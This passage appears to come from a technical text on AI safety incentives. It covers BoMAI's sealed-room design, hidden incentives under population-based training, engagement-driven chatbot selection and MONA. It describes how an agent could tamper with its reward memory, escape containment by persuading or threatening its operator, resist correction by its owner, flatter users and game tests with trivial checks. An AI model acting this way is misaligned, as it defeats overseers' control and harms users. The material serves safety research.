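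Cohen and colleagues also sketch a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. A Faraday cage around the structure blocks radio signals. The operator "types" by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, including the operator. They estimate that a nation or a large company could afford to build it. The design is supposed to limit how much information can leave during an episode, but it relies on assumptions about physics, including that its list of the ways information can travel is complete.

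### Unrolling the graph

Let A₁ be BoMAI's actions in one episode, M₁ the state of the room (including the operator) and R₁ the rewards. W is the outside world between this episode and the next. The next episode has actions A₂, room state M₂ and rewards R₂. The main arrows are A₁ → M₁ → R₁, M₁ → W → M₂ → R₂ and A₂ → M₂.

BoMAI chooses A₁ to maximise R₁ alone. Its actions can affect the outside world through the operator, but no path leads from W to R₁, because the operator gives all those rewards before the door opens. BoMAI therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world, however much it knows about that world. A path leads from A₁ through W to R₂, though, so an agent that maximised its rewards over all episodes could gain from influencing the world.

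Both the room and the short-term objective are necessary, as the table shows.

| Room | Paths through the outside world to this episode's reward | Paths through the outside world to later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | None | A₁ → M₁ → W → M₂ → R₂ |
| With network access | Action → outside world → room → R₁ | Several |

Some readers of the proposal have asked why an agent with no incentive to escape needs such an elaborate room. The walls remove a reason for the agent to influence the outside world, as well as making it harder to do so. With network access, the agent could hire someone to break in and threaten the operator into giving higher rewards before the episode ended.

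The room does not isolate one episode from the next. BoMAI remembers every earlier episode, so A₁ can affect A₂ through that record as well as through the world. The outside world can also affect BoMAI's rewards through the operator, for example if a manager tells the operator to reward shorter answers. The room provides outward isolation for a single episode, but not inward isolation.

### A reward in alterable memory

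The graph describes the real situation, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs and has to learn how its surroundings work. It starts with a huge set of world-models, which are programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards. It gives each model a prior probability, updates it using Bayes' rule, and plans each episode with the most probable model.

When BoMAI expects to learn enough from an episode, it may let a human mentor choose its actions. Cohen explains in the forum discussion that an agent exploring by itself might try something catastrophic to find out whether it brings reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates BoMAI starts with.

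BoMAI can predict its rewards accurately under different models of what the reward is. The operator's scores are stored in computer memory, which someone could alter later. In one world-model, the reward might be the number the operator gives, and in another, the number that memory eventually holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every past reward equally well.

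They can still recommend different plans. The following totals are illustrative.

| Plan | Reward is what the operator gives | Reward is what memory eventually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question well | 8 | 8 |
| Trick the operator into setting off later tampering | 7 | 10 |

An agent using the second model would choose the trick. In effect, that model contains a path that the designers' diagram lacks, from the action through the outside world to the current reward.

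More data from ordinary episodes would not help distinguish the two models. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, and in ordinary episodes that ratio is always 1. If the memory-based model starts out three times as probable as the other, it stays three times as probable until BoMAI tries to tamper.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties in a causal influence diagram do not immediately show that an agent will behave nicely. In the terms of the gridworld section, the objective diagram can lack an incentive that the subjective diagram contains. Because the data cannot distinguish the two models, the designers have to choose a prior that favours the right one.

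### Penalising memory within an episode

The remedy relies on when a model has to simulate the outside world. During an episode, an accurate model of BoMAI's situation only has to simulate the room. After the episode ends, it can compute what the operator did outside and how that affects the next episode. But a model in which later tampering changes the current reward has to predict outside events before it outputs that reward.

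Cohen and colleagues build this difference into the programs that serve as world-models. Each is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards to a third. It also has two work tapes for its calculations, one of fixed length ℓ and one of unlimited length. The machine alternates between two phases:

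- During an episode, it can read actions and output rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape. Its working memory is therefore essentially the ℓ cells of the short tape.
- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape to simulate the outside world, but it cannot output anything.

Limited memory is enough during an episode because the room has a limited number of possible states. The unlimited tape is needed because the world outside can be arbitrarily complicated, and what happens there affects the next episode.

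The prior then penalises memory use during an episode. A machine with S internal states has

Space = ℓ + log₂ S,

and its prior probability is proportional to

β^Space / (S² N_S),

where N_S is the number of machines with S states and β is a number between 0 and 1. The log₂ S term is there because doubling the number of internal states provides as much storage as one extra cell. An earlier version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), penalised only ℓ.

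For example, take two models that have the same number of internal states but need 100 and 102 cells. The larger model starts out 4 times less probable if β is 0.5, and 10,000 times less probable if β is 0.01. Once both models predict equally well, further data don't reduce this difference.

### The benignity theorem

Cohen and colleagues need to define what a world-model's reward output refers to before they can state a theorem about this. They define a feature as any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world. A world-model models a feature F if, for every sequence of actions, its predicted rewards have the same distribution as F has in reality. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising F in the world.

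A world-model is benign if it models a feature whose value in an episode does not causally depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode affect. A model of the number the operator gives is benign, but a model of the number that memory eventually holds is not. "Benign" has a narrow meaning here, since an agent planning with a benign model may still gain by deceiving the operator inside the room.

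The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model. A model is ε-accurate on-policy if the probabilities it gives to future events, under the policy BoMAI actually follows, are always within ε of the true ones. The assumption is that, for small enough ε, every non-benign model with this accuracy uses more space than μ. The intuition is that simulating the room and some of the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

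Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

The proof combines three facts:

1. BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes ε-accurate on-policy. This follows from an earlier theorem of Hutter's about Bayesian prediction.
2. Every non-benign model that is this accurate uses more space than μ, by assumption.
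3. With a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, the most probable model eventually uses no more space than μ.

If all three facts hold, BoMAI does not use a non-benign model late on, because such a model would be accurate and therefore larger than μ, which contradicts the third fact.

To prove the third fact, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models larger than μ into one weighted average. The true model makes the observed data at least as probable as this average does, except by luck. There is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the average will, infinitely often, make the data 100 or more times as probable as the true model does. So if β is small enough to give μ a prior advantage of more than 100 to 1, the chance that a larger model keeps returning to first place is below 1 per cent. The same argument works for a factor of 1,000 or a million.

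For any fixed β, some chance of failure may remain, and the theorem gives no way to calculate a safe value, because that depends on the unknown true model. A smaller β also has a cost. Their bound on the mentor's involvement is

E[Σ p²] ≤ η Ent(w) / (w(π^h) w(μ)),

where p is the probability of asking the mentor in each episode, η sets how readily BoMAI asks, Ent(w) is its initial uncertainty, and w(π^h) and w(μ) are the prior probabilities of the mentor's true policy and the true world-model. A severe memory penalty makes w(μ) tiny, so the bound allows far more requests for help.

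### Evidence for the assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten environments, they recorded the smallest network among the agents that used neural networks and scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables in the environment's state as a proxy for the environment's size.

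| State variables | Network width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

Larger environments generally went with wider networks, though not always. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and offer it mainly to show that people can test the assumption. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which is closer to the difference between the room and the room plus the outside world. They found no data for such a comparison.

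The link to the assumption is weak in other ways. At least five of the ten agents used methods such as deep Q-learning, which choose actions without learning a model of the environment. The width of such a network is a poor guide to how much memory an accurate world-model would need. The leaderboard also shows only the networks people submitted, which may be much larger than necessary.

In a prize-winning comment in the forum discussion, David Krueger raised the possibility that a world-model could reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. He was responding to an earlier prior, but the problem could affect the new one too. To predict the operator's scores, a model has to predict what the operator is thinking, which may include plans for after the episode. Predicting some events outside the room might then take little extra memory. The assumption requires only that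 it take some extra memory, but if the amount is small, β has to be very small for the penalty to be effective.

### An agent nobody can run

Cohen and colleagues admit that BoMAI is "wildly intractable". The theorems apply only if BoMAI's initial set of models includes a perfect simulation of everything that affects its observations. They compare the design to minimax, an exhaustive method for planning in games. Nobody could run minimax on a full game of chess or Go, but it came before practical programs such as AlphaZero.

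A commenter in the forum discussion replies that if an algorithm is safe only with unlimited computing power, we may learn little about usable systems from its safety. The commenter also points out that BoMAI considers every possible sequence of actions. With two options at each step, a 30-step episode has about a billion sequences, and the commenter suggests that a billion people might make better use of the same effort. Cohen answers that a practical version would replace exhaustive search with a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only promising sequences, but acknowledges that researchers would have to check whether each approximation makes the agent unsafe. Training might also undo the myopia of a practical version, which BoMAI has by definition.

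### Behaviour before the limit

The theorem describes what BoMAI does eventually and puts no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period is safe too. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it would take a long time to learn enough for an elaborate plan. The mentor can quickly teach it that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and an agent that believes this has no reason to make such plans.

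This lesson may not rule out the memory-based model. That model can also predict zero reward after the door opens in every ordinary episode, while predicting a high reward if someone later alters the memory.

The critical post *How BoMAI Might fail* uses a thought experiment in which an angel stops every attempted takeover just as the episode ends. BoMAI would eventually learn that these plans earn less reward than ordinary ones and give them up, so the angel would have to intervene only a finite number of times. The smaller the difference in reward, the longer BoMAI would take to learn this. In reality, there is no angel to stop the first attempt, and it might succeed.

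The commenter who questioned the design's efficiency also argued that the theorem might not need any special treatment of memory. Each time BoMAI acts on a mistaken belief about tampering and the tampering fails, that belief loses probability, so BoMAI can make this mistake only finitely many times, whatever prior it uses. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof in which BoMAI stops expecting tampering to increase its reward without having to try tampering first. The commenter doubted that the design fully achieves this, because other things could cause the same problem as memory.

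Cohen's reply identifies a real advantage of the memory penalty, which can count against a dangerous model before BoMAI acts on that model. But the theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer running BoMAI. If an early attempt at tampering succeeds, the theorem doesn't apply to anything that happens afterwards.

### What leaves with the operator

BoMAI's reward depends on convincing the operator, who may not notice that an answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues expect some deception but do not consider it dangerous, because people can discover the error outside the room and try again. For example, a team that has found a fault in one proposal could ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next one. Each round would make the team better at judging proposals.

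*How BoMAI Might fail* describes a case that would be harder to recover from. BoMAI might find a very persuasive argument that people should do whatever AI systems want. The argument would earn high rewards inside the room, and the operator would then take it outside, where it could spread. BoMAI could cause this spread without aiming for it, just as a recommender can polarise users as a side effect of showing them posts they already like. The diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on the outside world but allows an impact incentive, because the outside world is downstream of BoMAI's actions.

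BoMAI might also demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously than ordinary deception, but they doubt it would be extremely dangerous because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They also think that threatening a global catastrophe would probably not be its most credible option. The first reason holds if the operator recognises the threat, but it does not help with the persuasive argument, because an operator who believes that argument has no reason to do nothing.

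The physical barriers do little about either problem. *How BoMAI Might fail* notes that the vacuums and the Faraday cage separate the operator from the outside world but not from the computer, which can influence the operator through the screen. It also questions whether the sensors and controls that end an episode would be safe from interference by the computer. If the computer could interfere with them, the path from the outside world to the current reward could return.

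### How useful the agent would be

A benign BoMAI would give answers that look good to an operator in a sealed room, but those answers may not be correct. In the forum discussion, a critic argues that people relying on it would soon fall behind others whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. Cohen would still use it to help with research. A cancer specialist could ask it for a research proposal, test it outside the room and come back having learned something, even if the proposal failed. This use relies on the operator carrying information between episodes, and a harmful idea could get out the same way.

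Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to favour correct answers. One is to have two agents in the room debate a question, with the operator deciding who wins. Without a sealed room, either debater might gain by seizing control of the decision, but in a sealed room both would lose if the door opened early.

The other variant aims to improve the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator estimates the probability c that some event will happen. If BoMAI thinks the true probability is p, it tries to maximise

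p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c).

This is highest when c equals p, so BoMAI gains by giving the operator information that brings the two closer. BoMAI learns p from a log of how past events turned out, and it predicts that log as if its actions can't affect it. It therefore has no incentive to make an event more or less likely. The same idea kept the twin-network oracle from benefiting when its published forecast changed the outcome. This variant still needs the room because the agent might otherwise gain by replacing the operator with a better predictor.

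### Judging plans by the current reward function

Another way to deal with an alterable reward is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. In current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues describe in their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, the agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. A plan that changes the function therefore gains nothing from the higher scores the new function would produce.

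The heating controller's best policy scores 0.95 on average. Suppose the controller could instead rewrite its reward function to return 1 at any temperature, and would then never turn on the heating. An ordinary reward maximiser would choose the rewrite, because 1 is more than 0.95. A controller that judges both plans by its current reward function would leave the function alone, because never heating scores only 0.5 under that function.

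This approach avoids BoMAI's uncertainty about which physical quantity counts as the reward, but it is easiest to implement when the agent already knows the reward function. BoMAI has a person in the room because its designers did not know how to write a reward function for tasks such as judging a research proposal.

Isolation also does not remove incentives that pass through later decisions. Suppose the controller plans for two mornings, each starting cold half the time, and the owner intends to change the reward function after the first so that the controller saves energy by never heating. If the controller will follow the new function on the second morning, the two mornings are worth 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 under its current function. Preventing the change would raise the total to 1.9, so the controller has a reason to stop its owner from correcting it. A controller that planned for only one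 morning at a time would gain nothing by interfering.

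## Short-sighted learners under population-based training

BoMAI ignores later episodes by definition, but a trained system ignores them only if its training makes it do so. Training here includes everything that determines the final system, such as comparing several copies and keeping the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with learners that used only their immediate reward. They left the reward unchanged and added a second layer of training that repeatedly copied the best performers. Many learners then began giving up immediate reward to get more later.

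### Systems that change their own data

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, its inputs shift, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictions did not cause the snow.

A recommender can shift its data in two ways. It can change who its users are, for example by showing inflammatory stories that drive moderate readers away. This is covariate shift, a change in P(x), where x is the input. The recommender can also change how a given user responds, for example by showing a false story that makes similar stories more believable. This is concept shift, a change in P(y | x), where y is the outcome to predict. The published bank forecast caused concept shift because it made a bank with the same accounts more likely to fail.

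Such shifts can be desirable. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is what its designers want. But when a recommender scores better because hard-to-predict users have left, it has changed the task without getting better at it.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three questions about an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and absent if it would not.
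- It is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way, and eschewed if it does not.

For example, a classifier would score better by memorising the answers to its test set, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training. Similarly, a recommender may have an incentive to drive away unpredictable users, but a learning algorithm that gets no data on how it affects who visits will not discover this. Even with that data, the algorithm may not act on the incentive, because learning which posts drive people away may be too hard.

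In a causal influence diagram, this incentive appears only if the utility nodes include later rewards. If the only utility node is today's accuracy, no path leads from tomorrow's users to that node. The system still affects tomorrow's users, and a change in the training procedure can make it respond to that effect. Krueger and colleagues observe that developers often hide incentives instead of removing them, sometimes without realising it.

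It is difficult to tell from a learner's behavior whether an incentive is hidden, since a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it lacks capacity or training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call them unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of software.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

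In the reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, whatever the agent did before, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that starts after a cooperative action and always defects earns 1/2 once and −1/2 at every later step, for a total of −4 over ten steps. An agent that always cooperates earns 0.

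The arrows for two steps are A₁ → R₁, A₁ → R₂ and A₂ → R₂. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's discount factor to zero, so training gives no weight to later rewards. A₁ should then depend only on its effect on R₁, so the agent should defect, which passes the test. An agent that mostly cooperates fails, even though cooperation sounds like the better behaviour, because cooperating here means accepting less reward now to change one's future situation, as a recommender would if it polarised a user today to get more clicks next week.

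The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more or less likely according to the rewards that follow them.

### A supervised version

The other test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, and the variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden state s is 1 and zero when s is 0. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers.

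However, predicting more than 0.5 for y₂ sets s to 0 at the next step, which makes y₁ perfectly predictable. Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts two zeros has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its error on y₂ but removes the error of 1 on y₁, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent does not find this strategy, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, and the benefit arrives a step later. (The paper's introduction swaps the names of the two targets.)

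### Training a population

Jaderberg and colleagues introduced population-based training in 2017 as a way to adjust hyperparameters during training. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which developers otherwise choose in advance. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, the procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train every learner in the population separately for T steps. T is called the interval.
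2. Score each learner. In the unit tests, the score was the reward or negative loss on the last step of the interval.
3. Replace the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20 per cent. This is the "exploit" step, and it copies both parameters and hyperparameters.
4. Randomly change the hyperparameters of all the learners, but not their parameters. This is the "explore" step.

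The ordinary training in step 1 is the inner loop, and the other steps form the outer loop. Many other methods for tuning hyperparameters can affect a learner's behaviour only through its settings. Population-based training also copies the parameters that produce the behaviour, many times in a single run.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses population-based training with equations like those biologists use for natural selection, in which successful variants multiply and mutation supplies new ones. The analysis includes a guarantee that the method converges to the best hyperparameters. Which hyperparameters are best depends on the score developers use for selection, so if a learner can raise that score by changing its environment, selection may favour learners that do so.

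### What the unit tests found

The learners almost never failed either test without the outer loop, but often failed with it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 on the prisoner's dilemma, and found that the learners cooperated only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough.

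One of their two proposed explanations is that the outer loop works on a longer time-scale than the inner loop. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of the last T rewards, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1. This is consistent with the reward table. Compared with always defecting, always cooperating lowers the reward by 1/2 at every step but adds 1 at every step after the first. Over T steps, the total therefore changes by T/2 − 1, which is a loss of 1/2 when T is 1 and a gain of 4 when T is 10.

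This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. The other proposed cause is a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperative agents tend to have higher rewards, and the outer loop copies them.

The correlation can matter even without an outer loop, for example in Q-learning when the reward estimates cover only the current step. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But if the agent almost always repeats its previous action, defecting mostly earns −1/2 and cooperating mostly earns 0. The agent then mistakes an association for an effect, as in the clinic example.

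Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero that chose its action at random 10 per cent of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its value estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close together. Whenever the estimate for defecting was higher, the agent switched to defecting, earned 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, and the estimate fell again.

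This result is more fragile than the one for population-based training. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 agents mostly cooperated. All 10 started after a cooperative action and with an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. When agents did cooperate, the failure lasted, and it still appeared in runs of 50,000 steps.

### Selection as a causal path

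An example with five agents shows how copying can preserve cooperation even when T is 1. Krueger and colleagues describe the first steps, and the later ones follow from the same rules. There is no inner loop, and all the agents cooperate until A₁ switches to defecting. After each step, a copy of a top scorer replaces one of the lowest scorers. Each cell gives an agent's action (C or D) and reward.

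| Step | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ to A₅ | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | A₂ becomes a copy of A₁ |
| 2 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | A₁ becomes a copy of A₂ |
| 3 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | A₁ becomes a copy of A₃ |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | A₁ becomes a copy of A₃ |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | A₂ becomes a copy of A₃ |

Defection spreads to a second agent, but both defectors soon suffer from their own earlier actions, and after step 5 all five agents cooperate again.

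To represent this in a graph, let θ be an agent's parameters, K the decision about which agents to copy, and θ′ the parameters after copying. The extra arrows are θ → A₁, θ → A₂, R₂ → K and K → θ′. They create the path A₁ → R₂ → K → θ′, through which an action influences which policies survive. A myopic inner loop adjusts A₂ according to its effect on R₂ and takes A₁ as given. The outer loop selects parameters by all of R₂, including the part that comes through θ → A₁ → R₂, so θ is in effect its decision and R₂ its utility.

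The graph of a single action and its immediate reward is the same with or without the outer loop, and A₁ still cannot raise R₁ through A₂. But it would be a mistake to assume that R₁ alone shapes the policy. An experimenter could check this with the test used on the gridworld mouse, by removing the previous action's effect on reward and retraining. A plain learner would defect with or without that effect, while a population that had learned to cooperate because of it should go back to defecting once it is removed.

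Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* applies the same reasoning to AI motivations in general. In its causal graph, a motivation becomes common if it leads to behaviour that causes training or developers to select that motivation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the model leaves out an AI system's reflection on its own goals, which might matter more than selection.

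### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to hide the incentive again. They run N copies of the environment and move the learners between them at every step, with learner i in copy (i + t) mod N at time t. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, the next learner to occupy that environment gets the benefit. Because the outer loop compares learners with one another, helping a competitor lowers a learner's own chance of being copied.

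In the five-agent example, A₁ defects at step 1 and moves on. A₅ takes its place, cooperates and earns −1, so a copy of a defector replaces A₅. This process continues, and after the sixth replacement all five agents are defecting. Without swapping, the same initial defection died out.

When Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and failures in both unit tests fell to near the level of plain learners, with some exceptions in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of 1, learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

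If the number of copies, N, is larger than the interval, T, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop acts. With 10 copies and an interval of 100 steps, each learner would visit every copy ten times and could benefit from its own earlier sacrifices.

The method also assumes that the environment copies do not affect one another. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but groups of people are harder to separate. If each copy were a group of users on the same social network, a story shown to one group could spread to the others, and the recommender could encounter its effects after moving to another group.

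### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns to predict which article a visitor will choose, and the site puts one article at the top of the page. When a user sees an article, users of that type always become more interested in similar articles. Users' loyalty rises or falls with their interest in the top article, and loyal types visit more often.

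The experiment had 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, which were then repeated with the same random seeds under population-based training. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders. It changed no hyperparameters, so any difference came from the copying alone.

With copying, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. More accurate recommenders might cause larger shifts anyway, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. There was less shift with copying than with ordinary training below about 60 per cent accuracy, and more above it. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

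The simulation shows that selection can amplify a shift, but gives little idea of how large the effect would be on a real site. The simulation is built so that users' interests change even under ordinary training, and Krueger and colleagues call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests did.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. The copies of the site started with the same users but soon diverged, so a recommender that suited one copy was often wrong for the next. Without an outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder.

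### Language models and fixed tasks

Population-based training is still uncommon for language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first systematic studies of it. They trained eight copies of a model in parallel on tasks that a program can check, such as puzzles and office chores in simulated apps. When a copy fell far enough behind the best one, they replaced its weights with those of a stronger copy and randomly changed its training settings. On all four benchmarks, the populations did better than eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

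The outer loop in this design is very similar to the one in the unit tests, but the score comes from a fixed set of validation tasks. Solving one puzzle does not make the next one easier, so there is no equivalent of the arrow A₁ → R₂. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether selection would reveal an incentive to influence users. That arrow could appear if developers instead scored each copy by how users behave after days of contact with it. Selection for long-run results could also undo a deliberately short-sighted training method such as MONA, if developers trained several models with it and kept the best performer.

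### Choosing chatbots by how users behave

Companies already select chatbots in this way, though without large populations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training mostly optimises single replies to fixed conversation histories, with a reward based mainly on annotators' preferences. Meta then tests a new version on a random group of users, typically 10 per cent of traffic, and compares their engagement over a week with that of a group using the current model. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

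A week is long enough for a reply on Monday to affect whether someone returns on Thursday. The reply can change the user's habits, which affect the test result and therefore which model Meta keeps. Meta also switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced more engagement in these tests. Users' later conversations supply data for the next version, so their changed habits affect training through the data as well as the test results.

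The training took some account of later behaviour, since Nie and colleagues selected some training examples using a model that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. They did not measure whether the chatbot changed its users. Engagement could have risen simply because people enjoyed better conversations, and the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent.

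Eight live tests also exert weaker selection than a population of 1,000 learners with frequent copying. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes such tests as a kind of evolution in which only updates that keep users coming back survive. According to the post, though, each test supplies only one bit of information, whether to release the update, and this process has probably not shaped models much so far.

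A single decision can still let a bad update through. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in the live test seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. It attributes the flattery mainly to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The live test did not cause the flattery, but its result helped keep that behaviour in the released model.

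Models can also exploit user feedback without changing users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a reply would receive a heart emoji. The strongest version received 28 per cent more hearts in a live test, but heavy optimisation also taught models to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A short-sighted learner can find this trick because it works within a single reply. However, Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, so long-term behaviour influenced the choice of reward, although the reward covers one reply at a time.

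A company could imitate context swapping by giving each user a different version of the chatbot every day. A version that made people dependent on the chatbot would then lose many of the extra visits to competing versions. The same would happen to a version that taught people something useful, so the test would no longer detect good long-term effects either. The method would also require that users not influence one another and that the versions not share a memory of past conversations.

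### Testing a finished language model

The unit tests evaluate learning algorithms, and it is less clear how to apply them to a model that has already been trained. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by one of the paper's authors, discusses this problem but reports no results. Researchers could describe the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt, but the model's answer might depend heavily on the wording. The model might also cooperate because it is imitating the kind of person who would, rather than because its training selected for long-term reward.

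The author prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with a discount factor of zero. If the model still learned to cooperate, he would treat that as fairly strong evidence of danger and would not deploy it. Defecting would be less informative, because the paper is probably in the model's training data, and a capable model might recognise the test and defect in order to pass.

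## Training that ignores later rewards: the MONA experiments

A learner trained only on its immediate reward gains nothing by setting up an exploit for later. It may also be useless for work that takes several steps, because an early step often earns nothing by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), in which an overseer, either a person or another model, provides the foresight by judging how useful each action is likely to be later. Training rewards the action for its immediate result and for that judgement, but not for anything that happens afterwards.

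MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want, and a hack is multi-step if it needs at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. MONA does not address single-step hacks, such as a chatbot reply that flatters the user.

### Two training rules

In one experiment, a language model solves a programming problem in two steps. It first writes tests that a correct program should pass, and then writes the program. The reward for the second step depends on how many of the model's tests the program passes. The model can exploit this by writing tests so easy that almost any program passes them.

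Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose the action at step i that maximises

r_i + E[γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + … + γ^{T−i}r_T],

where T is the last step and γ is the discount factor. MONA trains it to maximise

r_i^I + r_i^A,

where r_i^I is the immediate reward and r_i^A is the overseer's approval. In practice, the model completes the whole task as usual. The training program then cuts the record into single steps and updates the model on each step's own score.

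In the experiment, the score for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. The other numbers in this table are illustrative and include no discounting.

| Tests | Weighted score for tests | Score for program | Ordinary total | MONA score for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step, writing the program, easier. MONA doesn't use the program's score to train the step that writes the tests, so it favours thorough tests, though only by 0.01.

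### Incentives at a single step

Farquhar and colleagues compare the two methods using causal influence diagrams, in which s_i is the state that follows action a_i. The states form a chain, a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_T, and each state has an arrow to its own reward. When an ordinary agent chooses a_i, all the rewards from r_i to r_T are utility nodes. The chain of states is the same for a MONA agent, because its action still changes the world, but the only utility nodes are r_i^I and r_i^A, each with an arrow from s_i.

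Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper states that an ordinary agent choosing a_i has an instrumental control incentive on every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T. A MONA agent has this incentive on s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but on no later state or reward.

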